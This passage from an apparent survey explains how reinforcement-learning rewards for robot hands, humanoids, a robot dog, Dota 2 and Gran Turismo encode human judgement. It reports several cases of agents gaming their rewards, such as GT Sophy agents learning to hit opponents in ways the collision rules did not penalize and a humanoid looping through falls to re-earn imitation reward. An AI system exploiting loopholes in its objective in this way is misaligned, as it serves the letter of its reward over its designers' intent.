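Some later designers put the purpose of a grasp into the reward. Pavlichenko and Behnke (2023), in *Dexterous Pre-grasp Manipulation for Human-like Functional Categorical Grasping*, trained a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand to pick up drills, spray bottles and mugs so that they are ready for use. A drill, for example, needs the index finger on its trigger. If the tool lies the wrong way round, the hand first has to push or turn it.

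In one version the policy receives a complete target grasp, with the position of the hand relative to the tool and the angles of the fingers. In the other it receives only a target for the tip of the index finger and the orientation of the hand, and learns the rest. The reward is for getting closer to the target, so it has the same form as Dactyl's angle term. Moving the hand 3.3 cm closer in one step, the most the arm's speed allows, gives a reward of 1, and moving it 30 cm closer gives 9 in total by any route. The human habit enters through the target, and the reward weights contribute little.

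Much of that habit comes from the tool, since its trigger was built for a human index finger. This reward rules out pulling the trigger with another finger, which a robot hand might otherwise do, as Dactyl's frequent use of its little finger suggests. Pavlichenko and Behnke say that leaving the other fingers free also makes it harder to ensure a grasp firm enough to lift and use the tool.

Another term penalizes arm positions from which the hand cannot move easily. It reflects the assumption that good handling keeps further movement possible, which Popov and colleagues' lifting reward had failed to ensure. The policy also worked on tools not used in training, but only in simulation.

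### Fingertips or the whole hand

Designers disagree about which parts of the hand should touch the object. Yang and colleagues trained a four-fingered hand to rotate objects about any axis with the palm facing any direction. Their reward function rewards fingertip contact and penalizes contact with the rest of the hand. It also penalizes torque, mechanical work, fast spinning of the object, and finger positions far from a standard pose.

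Tao, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Stable In-hand Manipulation with Finger Specific Multi-agent Shadow Reward*, write that rewarding success alone can produce unstable habits such as fingertip grasps, crossed fingers and too little contact. They want the object to stay near the centre of the palm and touch at least 10 of the simulated hand's 92 touch sensors. Yang and colleagues' reward would penalize much of that contact.

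Both choices suit their tasks. Yang and colleagues' touch sensors are on the fingertips, so the policy gets no information from contact elsewhere, and a hand that faces downwards cannot rest the object on its palm. Tao and colleagues have in mind fragile goods such as food and electronics, which a fall would permanently damage. Each reward depends on where the sensors are or what a drop would break, even though it looks like a general statement about careful handling.

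Tao and colleagues also reward the index, middle and ring fingers for contact, and the thumb and little finger for keeping the object central, because the team had found in earlier work that these two do more of the turning. That agrees with Dactyl's use of the little finger on the same model of hand.

Extra reward terms for careful handling can prevent a policy from learning the task. Yang and colleagues found that their contact and stability terms could produce a policy that held the object securely but never rotated it. They therefore multiplied these terms by a factor that grew with the average number of rotations per episode, much as Hwangbo and colleagues had phased in penalties for ANYmal.

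### A reward for a firm grip

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses*, trained a hand with 22 joints to move an object it is already holding to a target position and orientation. The policy receives a reward of 45 and a new target when the object has stayed close enough to the current target for 20 steps in a row, or one second. Each step on target also earns 0.5, so a completed target earns at least 55. The penalty for dropping the object is 80, about one and a half times the reward for a completed target, compared with two and a half times in Dactyl.

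Lin and colleagues added a term for grasp quality. They estimate how well the current contacts could resist a push or a twist in each direction and combine the estimates, giving the weakest direction the most weight. The policy keeps the full reward as long as this quality stays at or above its level at the start of the episode. Squeezing harder does not help beyond a certain force, and a separate penalty on torque discourages it. Together the terms reward a light grip with support from several sides, which is plausibly how people hold things they do not want to drop or crush.

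The grasp term is tiny compared with the reward for the task. Its weight is 0.05, so a grasp that has lost half its initial quality reduces the reward by 0.0125 per step, or 0.25 per second. At that rate, the penalty would take three minutes to cancel the reward for completing one target, and an episode lasts 20 seconds.

Even so, the term made a large difference on the real hand, where the policy completed a sequence of three targets in 8 of 10 trials with it and 2 of 10 without it. In simulation the effect was much smaller, with success rates of 59.1% with the term and 53.7% without. Without the term, the real hand gradually lost contact with the object and often dropped it. A loose grip may be less likely to fail in the simulator, since Lin and colleagues name imperfect modelling of contact as one reason for the remaining gap between simulation and reality. If so, the term protects against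 the simulator's errors as much as it encodes a person's view of good handling. It also made positioning slightly less accurate, raising the average position error from 4.8 to 6.4 mm.

Like the brick stacker's reward, this one gives reward for every step near the target. Holding the object exactly on target earns about 0.97 per step, so the 45 for completion equals only 2.3 seconds of staying there. Ignoring discounting, a policy that needs five seconds to reach each new target could earn more by letting the object drift out of range just before the 20th step and bringing it back. Lin and colleagues report no such behaviour, and their policies did complete targets. A policy that reached targets by chance early in training would have received the 45 long before it could learn to avoid completing them.

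Lin and colleagues write that the policy may use "effective but unnatural hand postures", because the target specifies only where the object should be, not how the hand should hold it. They suggest also giving the policy a target grasp, which would bring back the kind of human choice that Pavlichenko and Behnke's reward depends on.

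## Rewards learned from motion capture, 2017 to 2026

Showing a robot hand a target grasp is often easier than describing what it should do. Researchers who train whole bodies have taken this idea much further. Most people can see whether a walk looks natural, but hardly anyone could list the joint angles, timings and forces that make it so. A designer can instead record someone walking and reward the agent for moving like the recording.

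In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind write that demonstrating a complex behaviour is often the simplest way to communicate it, and that expressing it as a simple reward function is extremely difficult. Engineers also have to write a new reward function for every new behaviour. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) add that people can be very good at a movement and still struggle to explain how they do it. In their view, penalties on effort and impact take considerable insight to write and often improve the movement only modestly.

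To turn a recording into a reward, the designer still has to decide how to measure the similarity between two movements, and what to do when the agent's body or task differs from the recorded person's.

### Telling recorded movement from simulated movement

Merel and colleagues built on generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. The method adds a second neural network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish recorded movement from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a piece of movement comes from the recordings. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), so nobody writes a formula for how alike two movements are. The reward is 0.11 when D is 10%, 0.69 when D is 50%, and 2.30 when D is 90%. The two networks train in turn, so as the agent improves, the discriminator has to pick up subtler differences.

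People choose what the discriminator receives as input, and that choice matters a great deal. Merel and colleagues trained a humanoid with 56 motorised joints on less than 30 seconds of walking. At first the discriminator received the same information as the policy, mainly joint angles and joint speeds. The humanoid's arm movements, and to a lesser extent its leg movements, were unnaturally jerky. The team suspected that small errors in the joint angles add up between the torso and the hands. When they gave the discriminator the speed and rotation of the body, along with the vectors from the pelvis to the feet, hands and head, the movement improved dramatically.

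"Improved" here means that it looked better to the researchers. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good objective measure for the humanoid and relied on human judgment. For simpler bodies, they could check their method by imitating an agent trained on a known reward and scoring the copy on that reward. One of these tests shows that choosing the discriminator's inputs means deciding what counts as the same movement on a different body. A simulated arm with three segments learned to imitate an arm with two, although their joint angles have no natural correspondence, because the discriminator received only the vector from the tip of the arm to its target.

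Recordings can also affect behaviour without entering the reward. When Merel and colleagues rewarded the humanoid only for moving forward and started each attempt from a randomised pose, it learned an extremely unnatural sideways skip. When they kept the same reward but took the starting poses from the recordings, the gait was still awkward but much closer to a person's. The researchers describe this effect as reliable. Popov and colleagues had found something similar when they started their robot arm partway through the stacking task.

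The humanoid learned styles such as a drunken walk and a walk that imitates a chicken from single clips of about ten seconds, although the method did not work for every clip tested. Learning to get up from the floor took clips of two people and an extra reward for having its head at standing height. Even then, some of the trained humanoids stood up, fell over and stood up again in a loop. This may be because a fallen humanoid could earn the imitation reward again by copying the clips of people getting up.

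### Matching a clip frame by frame

Peng and colleagues thought adversarial imitation still compared poorly with standard methods in computer animation. They wrote the measure of resemblance by hand, which Merel and colleagues had wanted to avoid. Their policy receives a clock that runs from 0 to 1 over a clip. Thirty times a second, the reward compares the simulated body with the frame of the clip for that moment. The reward has four terms, in which e is the error in each joint, hand or foot.

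| What the term compares | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Joint rotations (radians) | exp(−2 × Σe²) | 0.65 |
| Joint speeds (radians per second) | exp(−0.1 × Σe²) | 0.1 |
| Positions of hands and feet (metres) | exp(−40 × Σe²) | 0.15 |
| Position of the centre of mass (metres) | exp(−10 × e²) | 0.1 |

These numbers reflect a judgement about what matters in a movement. An error of 0.5 radians (29 degrees) in a single joint lowers the reward by about 0.26 through the first term. A body in a perfect pose that lags half a metre behind the recording loses the whole term for hands and feet and nearly all of the term for the centre of mass, a total of about 0.24. The formula therefore penalizes one badly bent elbow about as much as being half a metre from the performer's position. It also penalizes elbow and knee errors of the same size equally, although a wrong knee angle is more likely to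 cause a fall.

The formula is still far more general than a table of style terms. The same four terms trained a simulated humanoid to perform 24 skills, including walking, crawling, cartwheels, baseball pitches and backflips, because the clip supplies the details of each skill. The maximum total reward is 1, and the policies scored 0.985 for walking, 0.951 for running, 0.729 for a backflip and 0.485 for a front flip. These scores measure how closely the character's motion matches the clip, not whether it lands the flip.

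The reward alone often did not teach the more acrobatic skills. A policy that cannot yet land a backflip earns less by jumping than by staying on the ground, so training discourages the jump it needs to learn. Peng and colleagues therefore started each attempt at a random frame of the clip, which sometimes put the character in mid-air and let it learn the landing first. They describe this as a second way for the agent to get information from the recording. They also ended an attempt whenever the torso or head touched the ground, so that the early training data would not fill up with a character struggling on the floor.

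To make the character do a job as well, they added a task reward and gave the imitation and task rewards a weight each. For walking in a commanded direction, the task reward was

exp(−2.5 × max(0, v\* − v)²)

where v is the speed in that direction and v\* the command. It penalizes going too slowly but not going too fast. The two weights set how far the character may depart from the clip to do its job.

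Peng and colleagues also trained a dragon and a Tyrannosaurus rex, for which no recordings exist, on movement that animators had drawn as key poses, so the reward encodes an animator's idea of how such a creature walks. The clips also suited some bodies better than others. A simulated Atlas, a 170-kilogram robot, matched the walking clip about as closely as the 45-kilogram humanoid did (0.988 against 0.985) but scored 0.477 on a spinning kick, against the humanoid's 0.748.

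### A style reward without a clock

A frame-by-frame reward ties the agent to one clip and its timing. With many clips, designers need an extra mechanism to choose which one the agent should follow at each moment. *AMP* (adversarial motion priors, 2021), on which Peng also worked, went back to a discriminator to remove both the hand-written imitation formula and the selection of clips. The discriminator supplies a style reward, and the designer adds a simple task reward.

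The discriminator now receives two successive states of the body, s and s′, and outputs a number D without knowing when in a clip they occur. Training pushes D towards 1 for pairs from the recordings and towards −1 for pairs from the agent. It does so by minimising a loss with three parts:

- the average of (D − 1)² over pairs from the recordings
- the average of (D + 1)² over pairs from the agent
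- w/2 times the average squared slope of D over pairs from the recordings

The last part penalizes steep changes in D around recorded movement. Without it, the reward could push the agent past the recorded movement and make training oscillate. Escontrela and colleagues set the weight w to 10 when they applied the method to a robot.

The style reward for a pair is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

The reward is 1 when D = 1, 0.75 when D = 0 and 0 when D = −1. Suppose a pair of states occurs with frequency p in the recordings and q in the agent's movement. Ignoring the slope penalty, the loss for that pair is smallest when D = (p − q)/(p + q).

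| The pair of states occurs | D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| only in the recordings | 1 | 1 |
| three times as often in the recordings | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| equally often in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| three times as often in the agent's movement | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| only in the agent's movement | −1 | 0 |

An agent that copies the recordings perfectly earns 0.75 per step, not 1, because the discriminator's best output is then D = 0. The reward for a movement also depends on how often the agent makes it. If the recordings show both trotting and pacing and the agent only trots, trotting becomes too common and earns less, which gives the agent some reason to pace as well. Unlike a hand-written penalty on bobbing, the learned style reward can give the same movement different values over the course of training, so nobody can read from it how much one behavior counts against another, as they could from a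 table of weights.

### Four and a half seconds of a dog

Escontrela and colleagues tested whether a learned style reward could replace the long tables of reward terms that engineers use for walking robots. They used 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. They fitted the dog's movement to the Unitree A1 by calculating the joint angles that would put the robot's feet in the right places, then calculated speeds from the differences between frames. The discriminator received the joint angles, joint speeds, foot positions, and the speed and rotation of the body.

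The reward at each step was 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times a task reward for following speed and turning commands. It included no penalties for bobbing, jerky commands or short steps. Training took 16 hours on one GPU and covered about 4.2 years of simulated time. The team compared the resulting policy with the one that had hand-written style terms and with the vibrating one, which trained on the task reward alone. All the figures below come from simulation. The cost of transport counts only the power the motors put into the movement, not what they absorb when braking.

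| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured speed, learned style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Measured speed, hand-written style | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Measured speed, no style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport, learned style | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport, hand-written style | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
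| Cost of transport, no style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

The policy that copied the dog was too slow at every speed, by 0.03 to 0.09 metres per second. The policy with the hand-written style reward was slightly too fast. It was closer to the commanded speed at three of the four speeds, but both policies had the same average error (0.06). The policy without a style reward was off by about 0.02. Both kinds of style reward therefore made the robot follow speed commands less accurately, in exchange for movement that a real robot could survive.

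The weights suggest why some inaccuracy was worthwhile. If the speed term inside the task reward had a weight of 1, as it did in the hand-written reward, an error of 0.1 metres per second would lower the total by 0.033. Starting from D = 0, the same loss occurs when the style reward drops from 0.75 to 0.70, which happens when the robot makes a movement about 20% more often than the dog. A robot could therefore earn more reward by moving a little too slowly than by matching the speed with movements that the discriminator can distinguish even slightly from the dog's.

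The learned style reward lowered the cost of transport by 21 to 32% compared with the hand-written one. Escontrela and colleagues attribute this to the efficient movement that evolution gave dogs and to the policy's changes of gait. The robot paced at low speed and changed to a canter when the command jumped from 1 to 2 metres per second, although no reward term linked gaits to speeds. The policy probably learned the link from the motion capture clips, since the discriminator received the body's speed along with the leg movements.

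The comparison is a weak test of that explanation, because the hand-written reward barely discouraged energy use. It has no term for power, and its penalty on torque, as printed, subtracts 0.0005 when the torques have a combined size of 50 newton-metres, while perfect tracking of the commands earns 1.5. A reward like Fu and colleagues', which produced recognisable gaits on the same model of robot with an energy term and no recordings, would have made a stronger comparison. The experiment does show that a few seconds of recorded dog motion can replace thirteen style terms that other engineers had to invent and tune, both in simulation and on a real robot. The real A1 followed changing commands and walked a course with sharp turns, at speeds the clips did not contain.

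### What people still decide

With a learned style reward, designers do not have to put a number on each feature of a good gait. They instead make judgments about the recordings and how to use them.

Someone has to choose whose movement to record. The A1 moves like one German Shepherd, and Merel and colleagues' simplest walker moves like one volunteer, subject 8 in Carnegie Mellon University's motion capture database. The same method reproduces a drunken walk just as readily, so "natural" in these papers means "like the recordings".

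The agent also loses style reward for any movement missing from the clips, however sensible that movement is. If the clips show a dog only pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot, the agent earns no style reward for sitting down or climbing a stair. Designers can compensate by weakening the style reward or recording more clips. In *T-GMP*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded more clips for a full-size humanoid called Kuavo. They built eight kinds of terrain in a motion capture studio, including stairs, beams and gaps, and recorded people crossing each one.

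Fitting the recordings to another body requires further decisions. In Guo and colleagues' data, the fitted movements left the robot's feet floating and its body tilted too far. The team therefore trained a separate simulated robot on each terrain to imitate the recordings within the limits of physics, and used about 30 minutes of these robots' movement as the new reference. To make movement on difficult terrain such as stairs and beams more human-like, they also added their own constraints on how the robot should lower its centre of mass and use its arms for balance. The final discriminator therefore compares the robot with simulated robots that learned from people under rules the researchers wrote.

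Merel and colleagues had the same problem even though they gave their humanoid the limb lengths of subject 8. They chose values that seemed reasonable for its other proportions and its muscle strength. When they played the recordings on this body, it floated above the floor or sank into it.

People still use their judgment to choose the discriminator's inputs. Escontrela and colleagues include the speed of the body, so their discriminator can penalize a robot for trotting faster than the dog did. Guo and colleagues include only the joints and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body, which leaves speed to the task reward. Neither includes forces, because motion capture does not record them. The style reward can therefore discourage wasted effort only if it shows in the movement, as vibrating feet do. A robot that tenses its motors against each other while it walks like a dog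 would lose no style reward.

Designers also have to set the weight on style, and they still do so by hand.

### Humanoid priors in 2026

Researchers have continued to train humanoid robots to imitate motion capture frame by frame. Guo and colleagues list *BeyondMimic* (2025) among these methods, which they credit with robots that jump, dance and do backflips. In *TAGA* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues compare tracking a recording to reproducing a memorised path. A fixed sequence of frames is little use to a robot crossing unfamiliar ground, because it has to choose its steps according to what it perceives. Both teams trained their robots with a discriminator instead of frame-by-frame tracking.

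Li and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 to cross gaps, beams and stepping stones, using human movement from AMASS, a large public motion capture collection, as the reference. They also trained a version without this motion prior, and ran 1,000 simulated trials per terrain. The version without the prior succeeded slightly less often on every terrain, including beams, where its success rate was 97.6%, compared with 98.5% with the prior. The largest difference, 3.9 percentage points, was on one of the two terrains that did not resemble the training courses.

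The prior mattered much more for the quality of the movement. Without it, the robot's knees collapsed inwards and it took short, shuffling steps, especially in turns. Jeon and colleagues had seen simulated legs turn inwards on a different humanoid, and had corrected them with posture terms. Li and colleagues report that the version without the prior was also far less robust on the real robot, where small disturbances destabilised it, but they give no figures. If that holds up, copying people protects the hardware and helps a policy work outside simulation, much as the engineers' style terms do.

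Li and colleagues still kept 29 hand-written terms alongside the prior, only five of which concern the task itself. The others cover torque, joint speed, acceleration, foot sliding, stumbling and feet that come too close together, among other things. Some of them may work against the prior. One penalizes the arms for leaving their default position and another does the same for the waist, but people move both when they walk naturally. A penalty of 2 applies whenever both feet are off the ground, which suits walking but not jumping a 1.2-metre gap. The jump is still worthwhile because a fall ends the episode and with it a survival bonus of 3 per step.

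Guo and colleagues kept a shorter list of twelve terms and added a penalty for bad foot placement. They report that the style reward makes the policy much less sensitive to the weights, so they can reuse one set in later training runs with little adjustment. Their weights for torque and joint acceleration are identical to those in the hand-written reward that Escontrela and colleagues had replaced using motion capture of a dog. The penalties are not the same size, however, because Guo and colleagues square both quantities. The motion prior was meant to make such terms redundant, but four years later Guo and colleagues use both.

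Agents learn some things from hand-written terms that they cannot learn from recordings. When Guo and colleagues removed the foot-placement penalty, the success rate for walking down stairs fell from 93.8% to 85.9%. People rarely land on the edge of a stair, but recordings don't show what they avoided, and the discriminator barely distinguishes a correctly placed foot from one a few centimetres too far forward.

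Their experiments also show a drawback of treating all recorded movement as one style. A policy trained with a standard motion prior succeeded more often on the beam than one trained without a prior (86.7% against 79.7%), presumably because the prior encouraged it to use its arms. It did worse walking down stairs (82.6% against 85.6%) and crossing a raised stage (90.3% against 93.4%). Guo and colleagues argue that a prior that ignores the terrain penalizes departures from the recorded style even when the robot needs them for balance. Their own version gives the discriminator a map of the ground ahead and generates reference movement to suit it, and it had the highest success rate on all seven terrains tested.

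They also compared how natural the policies looked by measuring the statistical distance between each robot's joint positions and those of the people in the recordings. Their method came closest on every terrain. This measure improves on judging by eye, as Merel and colleagues had to, but it defines naturalness as similarity to the same kind of recordings that the policy trained to match.

### Switching the prior off

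Another response is to copy people for some gaits and not for others. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, taught a pair of robot legs with 12 joints to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. They used a motion prior for the first three and switched it off for running and jumping. They reasoned that recordings of people contain few examples of such explosive movement, so a discriminator would keep the robot from using its motors' full strength.

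The idea is plausible, but Wu and colleagues give thin evidence for it. They write in the abstract that the selective approach beats a policy that uses the prior for every gait, but their results include no figures for such a policy. Their main comparison is between goose-stepping with the prior and jumping without it, so it cannot separate the effect of the prior from the difference between the gaits. Their statement that running with a prior would probably turn into a fast walk is a prediction.

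Where Wu and colleagues did use the prior, they gave it very little weight. For walking, they multiply the style reward by 0.3 and then by 0.2, so it adds at most 0.06 per step. Each gait also has a hand-written target for the hips and knees, a sine wave in time, and the hips alone can earn 0.96 per step for following it. These figures come from the printed formulas, and the team's code may scale the two parts differently. For goose-stepping, the style reward can reach 0.18, while the hand-written rewards for straight legs, a lifted calf and a kick of the foot have weights of 12, 8 and 6. The team specified most of the goose-step in reward terms, although a recording would seem the obvious way to convey a military parade convention with no basis in physics.

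In *GaitSpan*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) question the use of motion capture, arguing that human movement may not match a robot's proportions, motor limits or energy use. Their humanoid learns to jog and run by extending its own walking. They freeze a policy that can already walk, run its internal clock at several speeds, and train a new network to blend the resulting movements according to the commanded speed, while a second network adds corrections. They report that one policy trained this way, without any recordings, can walk, jog and run, and that the method works on five different robots.

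The running gait still depends on human choices. Lengthening the stride required a separate reward, which *GaitSpan* bases on the spring-loaded inverted pendulum, a standard model in which a body bounces on a leg that compresses and rebounds like a spring. Here a researcher's description of running replaces recordings of runners, as it did when Siekmann and colleagues specified gaits by the timing of the feet.

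## Teamwork and fair driving written into game rewards, 2018 to 2026

*GaitSpan* uses a reward based on an expert's idea of how to run. Teams that train agents for complicated video games have likewise based rewards on players' ideas of good play, including cooperation and sportsmanship.

AlphaZero needed only the result of each game as its reward, but a chess game lasts about 80 moves. OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, made about 20,000 decisions per match for each of its five characters. Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) aimed to maximize the program's chance of beating professional players, but a reward given only at the end of a match would leave the learning algorithm to work out which decisions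 had mattered.

Discounting makes a distant win count for even less. If H is the horizon in game time, a reward t minutes ahead keeps about e^(−t/H) of its value. In their smaller experiments, Berner and colleagues used a horizon of three minutes, so a win 20 minutes away that is worth 5 when it arrives is worth 0.006 now, the same as one piece of gold. During the main training run, they lengthened the horizon from one minute to 14. With a 14-minute horizon, the same win is worth about 1.2 now, or 200 pieces of gold.

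### What OpenAI Five earned

Each Dota 2 player controls a hero, who earns gold and experience by fighting and uses them to grow stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Unlike an Atari game, a match has no running score that a designer could use as the reward. Berner and colleagues wrote their reward at the start of the project, based on team members' familiarity with the game, and later made only minor changes. They rewarded what "humans playing the game generally agree to be good". These are the main entries in the reward.

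| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Gaining gold, per piece | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining experience, per point | 0.002 | That hero |
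| Going from no health to full health | 2 | That hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | That hero |

The negative reward for killing an enemy is a correction, not a moral objection to killing. A kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which the reward function counts separately, so Berner and colleagues subtracted 0.6 to keep the total from getting too large.

Human players are often cautious at low health, and the health reward encourages similar caution. Its curve makes health more valuable when a hero has little left, so falling from full health to half reduces the reward by 0.56, and falling from half to nothing reduces it by 1.44. The agents learned from play when to risk health, and they were more willing than people to attack with a wounded hero. Berner and colleagues thought they judged well when the risk was worthwhile.

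Two adjustments apply to these numbers. Heroes grow so powerful during a match that late events would otherwise dominate the total, so the program multiplies every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the time in minutes since the match began. After 30 minutes the factor is 0.22. A barracks then earns 1.3, well below the 5 for a win, although it has the larger number in the table.

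The program also subtracts the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If both teams collect the same amount of gold, neither team gains reward from it. This removes a way to earn reward by prolonging a match, and the reward, like a win, reflects an advantage over the opponent. Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that its guarantees do not apply.

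### Team spirit

Most entries in the table go to a single hero, but the team wins or loses together. Berner and colleagues therefore added a parameter called team spirit, τ, which sets how much heroes share. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the average over the team is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ) × ρ + τ × ρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps what it earns, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same amount.

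Suppose a kill early in the match brings a hero 300 gold and 200 experience points (invented figures). Ignoring any health lost in the fight, the killer earns 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.6. The dead enemy loses 1, which lowers the enemy average by 0.2, so subtracting that average adds 0.2 to the reward of every hero on the killer's team.

| Team spirit | Killer receives | Each teammate receives |
|---|---|---|
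| 0 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The team's total is always 2.6, but sharing changes what a hero will do for the others. Suppose a hero dies as bait, which earns the enemy one kill but lets teammates make two. With the same values, the bait receives −0.92 + 1.44τ. The sacrifice lowers its reward by 0.49 at τ = 0.3, breaks even at about τ = 0.64, and raises its reward by 0.23 at τ = 0.8.

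Sharing also changes the relative weights of the events in the table. At τ = 1, a hero's death subtracts 0.2 from everyone's reward and the loss of the courier subtracts 2. If only these entries counted, the team should accept nine hero deaths to save one courier. A death also hurts the team in other ways, such as by giving the enemy gold. Probably none of the developers believed that a courier was worth nine hero deaths.

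Berner and colleagues wanted heroes to end up sharing rewards fully (τ = 1), because they cared about the success of the team. But a hero that receives a fifth of the reward for everything its teammates do gets a noisy signal about its own actions, so they used lower settings to teach full sharing gradually, raising τ from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training. In short experiments, τ = 0 worked best at the very beginning and 0.5 worked better once the agents had some skill. They expected 1 to be best later but did not test it in those experiments.

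As training went on, OpenAI Five began to concentrate gold on its strongest heroes, as human teams do. Full reward sharing would encourage this, because a hero's reward no longer depends on who picks up the gold. But many other settings changed during those ten months, so τ may not be the cause.

### Progress, passing and collisions in Gran Turismo

Drivers in a race also have to respect their opponents. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent called GT Sophy for Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation racing game with realistic physics. They rewarded it ten times a second with a weighted sum of the terms below, tuned by hand for each track.

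| Term | Reward before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or zero while off course |
| Leaving the course | −(time off course) × speed² |
| Touching a wall | −(time in contact) × speed² |
| Tyre slip | Penalty when tyres slide in a direction they do not point |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, negative for ground lost |
| Any collision | −1 |
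| Hitting a car from behind | −(difference in speed)² |
| Unsporting collision | −1 |

On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, the off-course penalty grows with speed rather than with speed squared, because the squared version produced extremely large values. It is the only track whose reward includes the unsporting-collision term, and its reward has no tyre-slip term.

The progress term rewards speed but not overtaking, so an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it and collect the reward without risking a crash. The passing term adds a reward for overtaking. It applies to opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, so a complete pass earns 60 metres' worth of reward. Losing the position again takes the same amount away, so the agent can't gain reward by going back and forth, as the simulated bicycle did.

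GT Sophy's reward has no term for finishing first. With the published discount factor of 0.9896, the agent's horizon is just under ten seconds, so it has little reason to plan a whole race. Wurman and colleagues report that it passed at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving its opponent enough room to pass it back. It also tried hard to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, when a good human driver might wait. The short horizon probably contributed to both habits.

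### Too timid, then too aggressive

In organized races, judges called stewards decide whether a collision deserves a penalty. Their rules are ambiguous, and they consider context, such as how the contact affected the cars involved. The agent gets data from the game showing that it has touched another car, but not whose fault it was.

The first version of the reward penalized every collision. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the agent was sometimes too cautious in test races against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. It braked near opponents or gave way when they approached. To see the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. That agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

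The researchers next tried to penalize only collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agents learned to hit opponents in ways that were not penalized. Just over a week before the first public event, in July 2021, agents in a test race pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them too aggressively. The feedback was that stewards would throw the agents out of the real event.

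In the remaining week the team moved to a combination of penalties. A small penalty for any collision, regardless of fault, closed the loopholes. A penalty for hitting a car from behind grows with the square of the difference in speed, so a bump at a difference of 50 km/h draws 25 times the penalty of one at 10 km/h. At Sarthe, a larger general penalty had again made the agent timid, so the team added an unsporting-collision penalty, which applies when the agent rear-ends or sideswipes someone on a straight, or collides in a curve without having been hit from behind. The rear-end and unsporting-collision penalties are a rough version of what stewards look for, and the small general penalty covers collisions the other two miss.

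A general penalty for collisions made the agent timid in the first tests, but the small one used for the final agent did not. Sony AI attributes this partly to better driving. Larger networks, better training and more useful information about nearby cars let the final agent drive close to others safely. A poor driver can avoid collisions only by keeping away from other cars, so a penalty that makes it timid can still lead a skilled driver to drive fairly.

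Even with the reward unchanged, the opponents in training affected how the agents drove. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers, which did not vary enough, caused many collisions when they later raced against GT Sophy. Agents that trained against accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually ends badly, and kept their distance. The team trained the final agents against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents that it chose by hand.

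People also judged the results directly. After automatic tests of thousands of saved policies, a committee reviewed statistics and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists. For the start at Sarthe, where eight cars crowd into a tight sequence of bends, the team used a policy the test drivers found acceptable, then switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

GT Sophy lost the July event 70 points to 86 and won the October rematch 104 to 52. In July it received two collision penalties and a warning, while the human team received one penalty. At Sarthe in October it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Judged by the stewards' rulings, the agents' etiquette was close to the humans' but not clearly better.

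### Removing terms to find out what they do

If a reward term only speeds up learning, an agent trained without it should eventually play the same way. More training will not make up for the missing term if it expresses a value that the other terms do not cover. To tell which kind of term it is, researchers need enough training time and a measure of behaviour that does not depend on the reward.

In a small-scale test, Berner and colleagues removed every entry from the Dota 2 reward except winning and losing, and gave the agent a one-hour horizon. It learned much more slowly, but it reached a skill rating of 155, compared with 100 for a program that followed hand-written rules. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of the time. After watching the agent's matches, they thought it played less effectively early on but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. This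 suggests most of the removed entries served to speed up learning. The test does not show whether the agent would have caught up with OpenAI Five, which reached about 254 with far more training.

Human players usually spread out over the three lanes that connect the bases, but early agents preferred to move down one lane as a group of five. The team thought this sacrificed long-term resources for short-term reward, so they assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalized them for leaving. Early in the match the penalty was 9 units of reward a minute, so a hero that spent one minute outside its lane lost more than it would gain by winning. A later test showed that the lane assignments had helped little.

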